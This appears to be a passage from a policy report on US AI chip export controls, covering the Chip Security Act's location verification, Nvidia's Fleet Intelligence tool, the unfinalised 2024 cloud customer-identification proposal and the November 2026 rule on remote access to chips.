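The industry's main technical objection is that nobody has proved that chip location checks work at scale. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade groups in a letter calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill again, calling its requirements new, untested and perhaps unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

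The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, answers this in *The Chip Security Act*. It points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to Nvidia's own statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop." It also objects to the trade groups' demand that companies validate the technology at global scale before any mandate, arguing that they can't do so without deploying it.

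Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one politician's account, and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia has since begun requiring some customers to use its own location tool, which is better evidence that it can comply.

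The feasibility objection was reasonable against the original bill, which required location verification on every covered export within 180 days. It is much weaker against the revised text, which allows a year, accepts audits as an alternative and makes the requirement depend on what Commerce finds feasible. The association's concern about false alarms is still reasonable, because a prototype can show that timing-based checks work but not how often network congestion would make legitimate customers look like smugglers.

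The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives little indication of what the bill would cost Nvidia. It estimates that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, and that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. But that mandate covers only the duty of unlicensed companies to supply information. The office didn't count the cost of securing licensed exports, because federal budget law doesn't treat new conditions on an export license as a mandate.

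### Security and lost sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that hackers could exploit a location feature to find sensitive government or military chips, or to disable them. It adds that the extra components and processing would slow chips down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the feature could be a software update that uses the signing system already in Nvidia's chips, runs under the owner's control, and can't read the customer's data.

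The reply is mostly convincing on performance. The June 2026 amendment says it doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location features that require hardware changes, and answering an occasional signal takes an AI chip almost no work. The reply is less complete on security. Any software that communicates with an outside server can have flaws, and a database of chip locations would be worth stealing even if the chips were perfectly secure.

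The fund also says that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found a problem. But both the bill as introduced and the June 2026 amendment let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The amendment extends this duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding an exported chip. Even without a live feed, a foreign customer should assume that the US government could find out where its chips are.

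According to Transformer, Nvidia's deeper concern is that foreign customers would trust its chips less. Nvidia has also questioned the need for the bill, saying the chip diversion that authorities and the media have found is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. That figure is uncertain because smuggling is hard to measure, but even a fraction of that many chips would be enough to train advanced models.

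In response to concerns about lost sales, supporters argue that verification would let Washington approve more exports, since officials could be more confident about where the chips would end up. The bill asks the Commerce Department to recommend looser rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't require the department to adopt them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of license denials. Nvidia's reluctance is understandable, because it would take on a definite obligation that might not lead to more export approvals.

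### Does the bill require a kill switch?

The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, though critics had grounds for concern in May 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law based its kill-switch objection on section 4(b) of the introduced bill, which ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. Disabling a chip is one way to do that, and if Commerce had decided that such a feature was appropriate, the bill would have made it require the feature on new exports.

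The July 2025 draft removed that part of the study and added a clause about kill switches, which the June 2026 amendment keeps. Under the clause, nothing in the measure directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. A chip moved from Malaysia to China might fail the location check, but it would work as well as before.

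The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause states only that the bill doesn't require them. Another clause in the June 2026 amendment preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so the bill wouldn't remove any authority Commerce may already have under export law to demand a kill switch. The amendment also lets the department study and later require "enhanced" mechanisms, but the kill-switch clause applies to those too.

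Companies have a better argument when they worry that location checks could lead to a stricter law. Infobae reports that Foster has said he will propose a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, which would be much closer to the CNAS design. Chip makers can reasonably fear that a location system would make such a law easier to pass, since the network of servers and signed replies would already exist. But this is an objection to Foster's future bill, and Congress could accept location checks and still reject operating licenses.

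### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia was building a location tool while its trade association was opposing the bill. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. The product became Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

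A data center operator installs a small program, or agent, on its servers, and the agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can see its chips on a dashboard. Most of the data concern maintenance: power use, temperature, memory and network performance, hardware errors, and whether drivers and firmware are consistent and genuine. Nvidia published the agent's code so that customers can check what it does.

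Location is a small part of this, but it is the part that interests Washington. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can show where each chip is operating but can't disable chips or change how they behave. Jacobs also notes that an optional tool is weak against smuggling because a smuggler wouldn't install it.

Nvidia began to close that gap in November 2026. Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The rule applied to new partners. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enroll to keep their status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

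On November 30 Nvidia went further and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia chose this policy itself, but announced it a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*), when a mandatory version was close to passing. The company was also under heavy pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

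CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center chips by then, and that Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The bill's supporters believe smugglers took even more chips, 140,000, to China in 2024, so the program would have to grow a great deal to cover the exports at risk.

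### When the vendor does the monitoring

Nvidia makes foreign customers install software that checks chip locations, so it is hard for the industry to argue that such checks are unworkable. But having the vendor run the checks instead of the state also changes who can see the data, who sets the rules and what happens to a customer who refuses.

A neocloud that rejects Fleet Intelligence breaks Nvidia's terms, whereas a company that violated the Chip Security Act would break US export law and risk civil or criminal penalties. Nvidia can act faster than Congress, and a neocloud that depends on its chips may fear losing them as much as a fine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties, so it is uncertain what the company would do. Its customers also don't get the public consultation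 or the time to repair a failed check that the June 2026 amendment provides.

Vendor monitoring can also be more intrusive than a government check. The bill's check needs little more than a chip's identity and approximate location, while Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use and how busy the chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that power patterns could reveal when a customer is training a model. Nvidia shares in some neoclouds' rental income, so data on how busy their chips are would be commercially valuable to the company. Customers have agreed to share the data for maintenance, but they might object if Nvidia used it to negotiate prices or choose which neoclouds to support.

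Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be policing. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. He may be right, but investigators have little reason to accept a seller's own count of the chips it sold to a suspect customer. Audits by Commerce would be a better check, provided its staff can test the data independently rather than rely on Nvidia's dashboard.

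The two systems may differ little for a foreign customer worried about the US government, because Nvidia's tool exists partly to supply evidence for US audits. They differ more in their effect on competition. A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's terms can buy AMD's chips instead. The Chip Security Act would apply to both companies' exports, which would remove Nvidia's disadvantage against AMD but give customers who want to avoid American monitoring a stronger reason to consider Huawei.

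## The 2024 US proposal that cloud providers identify customers and report AI training

The Chip Security Act deals with chips exported from the United States, but foreign developers can also rent chips located in the country. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. As far as public records show, the department never put the rule into force, but the companies' replies to the proposal contain their most detailed arguments against compute monitoring.

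The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined instructions from two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 AI order added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

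### What the rule would have required

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would then have verified the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. They could have used any verification method that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have kept the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certified the program to the department every year.

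Many customers buy cloud services through a reseller, so the provider would have had to make its foreign resellers run the same checks. If a reseller failed to do so and didn't fix the problem, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The AI provision covered any deal with a foreign person that "could result in" the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. These included finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and producing disinformation. The department planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model later. A provider would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the planned dates of the training run. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained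 model) and list any serious breaches in the past four years.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which rents 5,000 chips to run its chatbot, were French. The provider would have had to verify the identities of the company and its foreign owners. If the developer also wanted to train a new model on those chips, the provider couldn't have known whether to report the training until the department published its conditions.

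Finally, the Commerce secretary could have banned or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in a particular country, after finding that they used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. This was a kill switch in the broad sense that the government could have ordered a provider to cut off a customer. It would have been useless in an emergency because the draft gave providers 180 days to comply. An order would have expired after a year unless the secretary extended it. Training a powerful model would not have been enough to justify a ban.

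### The conflict with privacy law

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the department received nearly 500 comments. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out basic computing power and storage. The most serious legal objection was that the AI reports would break the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers.

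BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, compared the proposed report with the Act item by item. Under the Act, the government needs a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses from a provider, a court order to get other records, and a warrant to get the contents of communications. The draft required providers to send the customer details, and probably the other records, without a subpoena or court order. Some details of a training run might count as contents, which require a warrant.

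A Commerce Department rule can't override an act of Congress, so a provider that reported a customer could have been sued for breaking the Act, while one that didn't report could have faced a penalty from Commerce. BSA put the civil penalty at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and the criminal maximum at $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Customer consent might have resolved the conflict. The Act allows some disclosures when the customer consents, as BSA acknowledged, so a provider could have required consent from anyone renting enough chips for a large training run. BSA preferred that foreign customers report to the government themselves and that the provider only check that they had done so.

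The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud providers, web hosts and domain name companies, raised a different legal problem. It said providers couldn't tell how much checking was enough. To know which customers were foreign, a provider might have to verify everyone, including Americans, and the draft had no safe harbor for a company that made a reasonable effort and still got it wrong. The coalition also objected that the department planned to define the reportable models without public comment. This was a fair complaint, because that definition would have determined how many customers a provider had to report.

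### Trust, cost and competition

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* argues that customers store sensitive data with cloud providers because the providers can't look at it. The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China. Eleven trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, warned in a joint letter that foreign customers might think American providers were collecting personal information for the police, and that this could worsen disputes with the European Union over data transfers.

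This concern was partly justified. The AI report would have included the internet addresses a customer used to manage its account, with the date and time of each visit, and it's hard to see why the department needed this log to learn about a training run. But the draft wouldn't have required providers to read customers' models or data. The council's argument applies more directly to inspecting workloads than to checking identities, which banks do without losing most of their customers.

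Regulators and industry disagreed about the rule's cost because they assumed different kinds of identity check. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumed 20 minutes and $39 per new account, and estimated the rule's total cost at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. In response, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of banks in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

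Neither figure is a reliable guide to what the rule would cost. The bureau's upper estimate assumed that each company would check 1,000 new accounts a year, which is probably far too low for the largest providers. But it also counted 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which the bureau thought the rule wouldn't affect. The coalition's bank reviews are probably more thorough than anything a web host would need for a customer renting one server. If checking a small account did cost $4,500, a provider checking 1,000 of them a year would spend $4.5 million, and many of those accounts wouldn't be worth keeping. For a customer spending more than $100 million on a training run, $4,500 would be trivial. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every customer but a weak one to checking only the few who can train the largest models.

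Microsoft made a similar distinction in its filing. It asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and argued for more targeted checks, according to Friedman (2024), *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. BSA also accepted that customer identification could play an important role if it focused on the most capable models. The big software companies therefore objected to the breadth of this rule but did not reject customer identification altogether.

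The US-China Business Council said Huawei and Alibaba would likely gain customers from US providers, especially in developing countries where customers worry less about foreign data collection. BSA added that customers might choose a foreign provider to avoid waiting for an identity check, and asked the department to let them use their accounts during the check. Both arguments are plausible, but neither group named a customer who had threatened to leave or estimated the lost sales. A developer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips also has far fewer alternatives than a small business looking for a web server.

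Several groups also doubted that identity checks would stop dangerous customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. A state-backed hacker can rent one server with a stolen identity and abandon it the next day. Someone training a large model runs up very large bills over months, which gives the provider more time and more reason to investigate. But the alleged smuggling scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers suggests that front companies can also operate on a very large scale.

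### What providers can see

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the department that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and can't know when a customer is training an AI model. The US-China Business Council made a similar claim but attributed the lack of access to privacy and security. Both claims are largely right about the contents of a workload, but the coalition's is too broad if it also covers the workload's size.

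*Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues discussed earlier, explains that providers can already use billing records to work out the maximum size of a training run. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate a contract, and may describe their plans in the process. The draft rule relied on providers learning about training this way. In its first example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications meet the department's conditions, so the provider learns of the training from the contract.

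The physical arrangement of the chips is another clue to whether a customer is training a large model. Training splits one calculation across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. A company that rents the same number of chips scattered across ten countries is probably serving users instead.

Network traffic and power use can also help distinguish training from other workloads. During training, the chips typically calculate for a short time, exchange results and start the next step together. This produces regular bursts of traffic between chips, and their power use can rise and fall in the same rhythm. Chips that serve a chatbot respond to users' requests, so their activity tends to follow users' daily routines. The software mentioned earlier, which classified workloads with 95 percent accuracy, relied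 on differences like these.

Distinguishing training from serving a model to users has probably become harder since 2024. Developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is part of training but looks a lot like serving a chatbot. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding delays or pointless calculations, though this would waste expensive chip time.

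Providers may already have tools for some of these measurements, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. But that tool needs software on the servers, and some customers rent whole machines and control everything that runs on them. The provider can still measure electricity and network traffic from outside these machines, but in less detail.

None of these measurements shows what a model can do. A provider could see that 20,000 chips were probably training something, but not whether it was a weather model or one that could find software vulnerabilities. Even the developer may not know what a model can do until training ends. This was a serious flaw in the draft because it based the duty to report on potential capabilities. As BSA pointed out, the provider also had no obvious way to learn about its customer's past security breaches unless the customer told it.

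The draft also made it risky for a provider to avoid learning what its customers were doing. It defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something was true, which the department could infer from a company's "willful avoidance of facts." A provider that had promised customers not to look at their workloads might have worried that the department would treat the promise as avoidance.

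### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing uses the sealed area described earlier to protect data even while a chip is processing it, which ordinary encryption can't do. If the protection works as designed, the provider's own staff and software can't read what is inside.

| Information | What the provider can normally learn | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and bills | Who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long | No change |
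| Chip layout | Whether the chips could train one large model together | No change |
| Network traffic | The timing and volume of data, and the contents if unencrypted | Timing and volume remain visible |
| Power use | How busy the chips are, and sometimes the type of work | Largely unchanged |
| Code, data and model | Sometimes readable, though contracts usually forbid looking | Hidden |

Confidential computing strengthens the companies' argument about the contents of customers' workloads but hardly affects their ability to measure the size of those workloads. It could also help a regulator, because the protected area can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. If an approved program inside it counted the operations in a training run, the customer could prove that the total was below a limit without revealing the model. The meter that O'Gara and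 colleagues described in 2025 would instead count the work in the chip itself.

An attestation can show that an approved program ran, but it proves only what that program was designed to check. Someone still has to decide whether the program would detect a dangerous model. The attestation also doesn't cover work the customer did elsewhere. For now, a limit on the number of operations is much easier to verify than a limit on capabilities.

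### How many chips would cross the threshold

BSA suggested requiring reports only above a fixed amount of computation, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's AI order. A provider could apply such a threshold using the billing-record estimate described earlier.

A customer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and achieves 40 percent of that, slightly more than the 34 percent Heim and colleagues used. Together the chips would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 12.5 million seconds.

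| H100 chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of peak | Days at full speed, the fastest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 | 231 |
| 20,000 | 145 | 58 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 12 |

The last column is more useful to a provider, which may not know how efficiently its customer uses the chips. With 20,000 chips, no customer could cross the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic before day 58, so the provider could wait until then to ask what the customer was doing. Some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, so a cautious provider would ask after 29 days. Newer chips are faster and would shorten these times.

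The 145-day run would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, so a provider would have very few such customers to check.

The calculation would miss a training run split between two providers, even with complete billing records. A developer could train for 70 days with one provider, then copy the partly trained model to another and finish there. Each provider would see about half of the run, and neither would know that the total had crossed the threshold. A regulator could detect this only by combining reports from both providers, which would require setting the reporting level well below 10²⁶.

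### Narrower versions of the rule

BSA admitted that its threshold would catch some harmless work and miss powerful smaller models, but providers could measure whether a customer had crossed it. BSA's plan for customers to report themselves depends on that measurement, because a provider can't check for a missing report unless it knows which customers are renting enough chips to need one. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about AI models. Customers could lie in either case, so providers would still need to compare the statements with billing records.

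The joint letter suggested limiting the AI reports to countries of concern. This would reduce friction with allies, and the French developer would no longer worry about its provider reporting it to Washington. The provider would still need identity checks to find out who owned the customer, because a Chinese company could rent chips through a subsidiary in France.

The trade groups generally preferred a third option, which the draft already included in part. A provider could have avoided the customer identification requirements by running an approved program to detect and stop abuse, for example by watching for suspicious account activity. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, supported this option in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), but asked for minimum standards, time to set up a program and a fair process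 before the department revoked an exemption. BSA also wanted a right of appeal.

Abuse-prevention programs make sense against hackers, whose behavior often gives them away. They are less useful for AI training, since a company training a dangerous model may pay on time and attack nobody. The draft reflected this difference by still requiring AI reports from providers with approved programs. BSA and the joint letter both asked the department to split the rule in two, with broad abuse prevention for ordinary accounts and a threshold for the largest AI customers.

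### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. That order had directed the Commerce Department to require the AI training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers, so those parts of the proposal lost their main legal basis. Trump's 2021 order and the national emergency it relies on remain in effect. The department could therefore still finalize the parts that require customer identification and let it restrict accounts.

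The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized the 2024 proposal, and a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final version. The entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) on FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules, lists no final version. The entry isn't conclusive, because it is undated and the site gathers its information automatically, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Most likely, no part of the proposal is in force. The department has since used export controls instead to deal with foreign customers' use of rented chips, including guidance in May 2025 and a rule in November 2026.

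## The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips that they aren't allowed to buy. It took effect on November 19. Like the unfinished 2024 proposal, it depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. The 2024 draft would have made American providers report to the government. The new rule instead makes chip sellers question the operators of foreign data centers before shipping.

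### How Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries for entities headquartered in China. After that, a Chinese company couldn't buy such chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent time on chips that a Malaysian company had bought. BIS had advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

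Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Data centers abroad have accounted for about 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity, according to unnamed research cited in Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). The Chinese technology company Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

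### Who needs a license

Under the main provision, a company needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

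The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance." A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s would exceed the limit.

This is a low threshold. BIS appears to count the covered customers at a data center together, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would exceed it. BIS also combines the capacity of separate data centers that share work over a network. At full speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order. The new rule therefore covers far more than the largest training runs, including everyday uses such as running a chatbot.

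If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which also needs a license. American companies' foreign data centers aren't exempt. Oracle's lease to Tencent would be more than 130 times the limit even if all the chips were H100s.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia. If it had a Chinese parent company, it would exceed the limit more than six times over. The rule could also cover a French developer, because its introduction includes customers that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Read literally, that could include a French developer whose chatbot serves a Chinese hospital group. The 2024 draft would have required providers to identify the developer, and this rule can also require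 them to learn about the developer's customers.

One exception covers "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The data center must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify.

### What sellers and data centers must prove

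A seller needs a license under this provision only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. As in the 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

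If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. It must also warn the buyer that serving Chinese companies above the limit later would require a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

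The 2024 draft had a similar passage about companies that avoid learning inconvenient facts, but the presumption in this rule applies when someone else stays silent. A server maker in Texas can get in trouble because a data center in Johor won't discuss its customers. The server maker's safest response is to stop selling to it.

A separate provision requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the buyers, products and quantities (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A Singaporean neocloud with no Chinese customers therefore needs a license for new chips, while Microsoft can equip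 a data center in Singapore without one. The provision favors American companies, which complained in 2024 that regulation would favor their foreign rivals.

### The 90-day period and older rentals

Data centers that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days to continue. Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. Data centers that miss it face future export restrictions, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule doesn't define "significant," but A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both expect it to include anything above the 12 million limit.

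The Financial Times described the deadline differently, reporting in a story republished as CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that cloud providers must get a license by proving that their users don't include restricted companies. The law firms' reading makes more sense, since a provider with no such customers would have nothing to license under this provision. Still, the discrepancy suggests that the rule confused the companies that had to follow it. An executive at a cloud provider told the newspaper there was "no guidance on execution."

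BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. It says the rule has always required a license when a Chinese company used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power, and that companies that violated this requirement should report themselves. A provider that relied on the agency's earlier advice about computing services could now learn that, in the agency's view, its suppliers had needed a license since 2023. The companies' complaints about legal exposure have more weight than they did in 2024 because the uncertainty comes from the regulator's own statements.

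The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. The identity checks proposed in 2024 for foreigners who rent those chips apparently never took effect. A Chinese company that loses its lease on chips in Malaysia might therefore try to rent chips in Virginia, although other US restrictions could still prevent it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the same subject, but by late November it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months. According to a congressional description quoted by WilmerHale, the bill would expand the government's power to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies, including AI chips, through cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the additional power, but then issued the November rule even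 though the bill had not become law.

BIS ties its rule to the export or transfer of physical chips, which it already regulates. The bill would let the government regulate remote access directly, without having to treat a new rental customer as a "transfer" of a chip that hasn't moved. It could also provide a basis for regulating rentals inside the United States. But the congressional description presents the bill as a grant of authority, so Commerce would presumably still have to write a rule with limits and exceptions.

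CNBC reported in November that Nvidia had warned customers about the bill. Nvidia reportedly said the bill would give Washington broader authority over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action, as Singh recounts in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* links the warning to the November rule and mentions lawsuits, but according to the article, the warning was about the bill.

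Nvidia is right that the bill would expand the government's authority, since that is its stated purpose. The claim about legal action is true in the narrower sense that a company could face penalties under export law for breaking a rule made under the bill. Nothing in the congressional description suggests that private parties could sue. Foreign data centers already face much of this risk under the November rule.

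The bill would probably matter most to Nvidia and its customers in court. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule, and a company challenging the rule could point out that BIS had asked Congress for more power. If the bill became law, that argument would be much weaker.

### Nvidia and its sellers restrict Chinese customers

Nvidia reportedly began limiting its partners' Chinese business before the government did. On November 3 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Libertad Digital's *Nvidia limita el acceso de China a sus chips* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's report, Nvidia introduced the requirement in the summer and applied it to new contracts worldwide. Its sales and regional teams passed the requirement on verbally, and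 the company did not put it in official documents. Two people familiar with the decision said Nvidia wanted to head off criticism from American lawmakers.

Reuters couldn't immediately verify the FT report (The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but told the news agency AFP that US policy encourages clouds to "win business everywhere they can" (Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). That statement is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese customers.

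Without a written policy, it is also unclear what the 51 percent measures. The Financial Times report refers to services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* refers to revenue. CNBC later reported that Nvidia had said it wouldn't sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. If Chinese customers pay more per chip, a provider could pass a test based on chips and fail one based on revenue.

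On November 26 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that after BIS announced its rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they couldn't buy chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*). The reported condition is much stricter than the rule, which allows rentals below the limit and lets companies apply for a license above it.

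The table shows what each restriction would mean for a neocloud with 10,000 B300 chips, assuming that Nvidia's limit counts chips.

| Restriction | Most chips that Chinese customers could rent |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported 51 percent requirement | 4,900 in total |
| BIS's reading of its 2023 rule | 5,000 for any one company before a license is needed |
| BIS's November 2026 limit | 222 in total before a license is needed |
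| Sellers' reported refusal | None |

The same week, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Three people said Dell, Supermicro and other companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had told buyers that Nvidia wouldn't allow their orders to ship. The newspaper said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A source quoted by Indian Defense News said there was a way to release the orders eventually, but gave no date. Nvidia declined to comment to the Financial Times.

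Nvidia halted the shipments days after reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned on November 12. The company was also under pressure over Megaspeed. Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List that week, so suppliers now need a license to send it goods covered by US export rules, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia therefore had reasons beyond the rule's wording to look strict.

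The halt could also hurt customers the rule was not meant to restrict. Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, announced two data centers in Malaysia to support OpenAI's operations and later agreed to rent Nvidia computing power in the region to Meta. A long halt could delay both American companies' access to that computing power.

### What neoclouds and Nvidia could lose

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese technology groups were the biggest clients of Southeast Asia's data centers. There is no reliable figure for their share of the region's demand. The 24 percent estimate is the share of China's computing capacity that is abroad, not the share of Southeast Asia's capacity that Chinese companies rent. One Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

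Lenders' reactions are an early sign of the damage. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Financial Times reported that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project and that ByteDance might drop the deal. A neocloud usually has to pay for its chips before it earns rent from them, so losing one large customer can stop a data center from being built.

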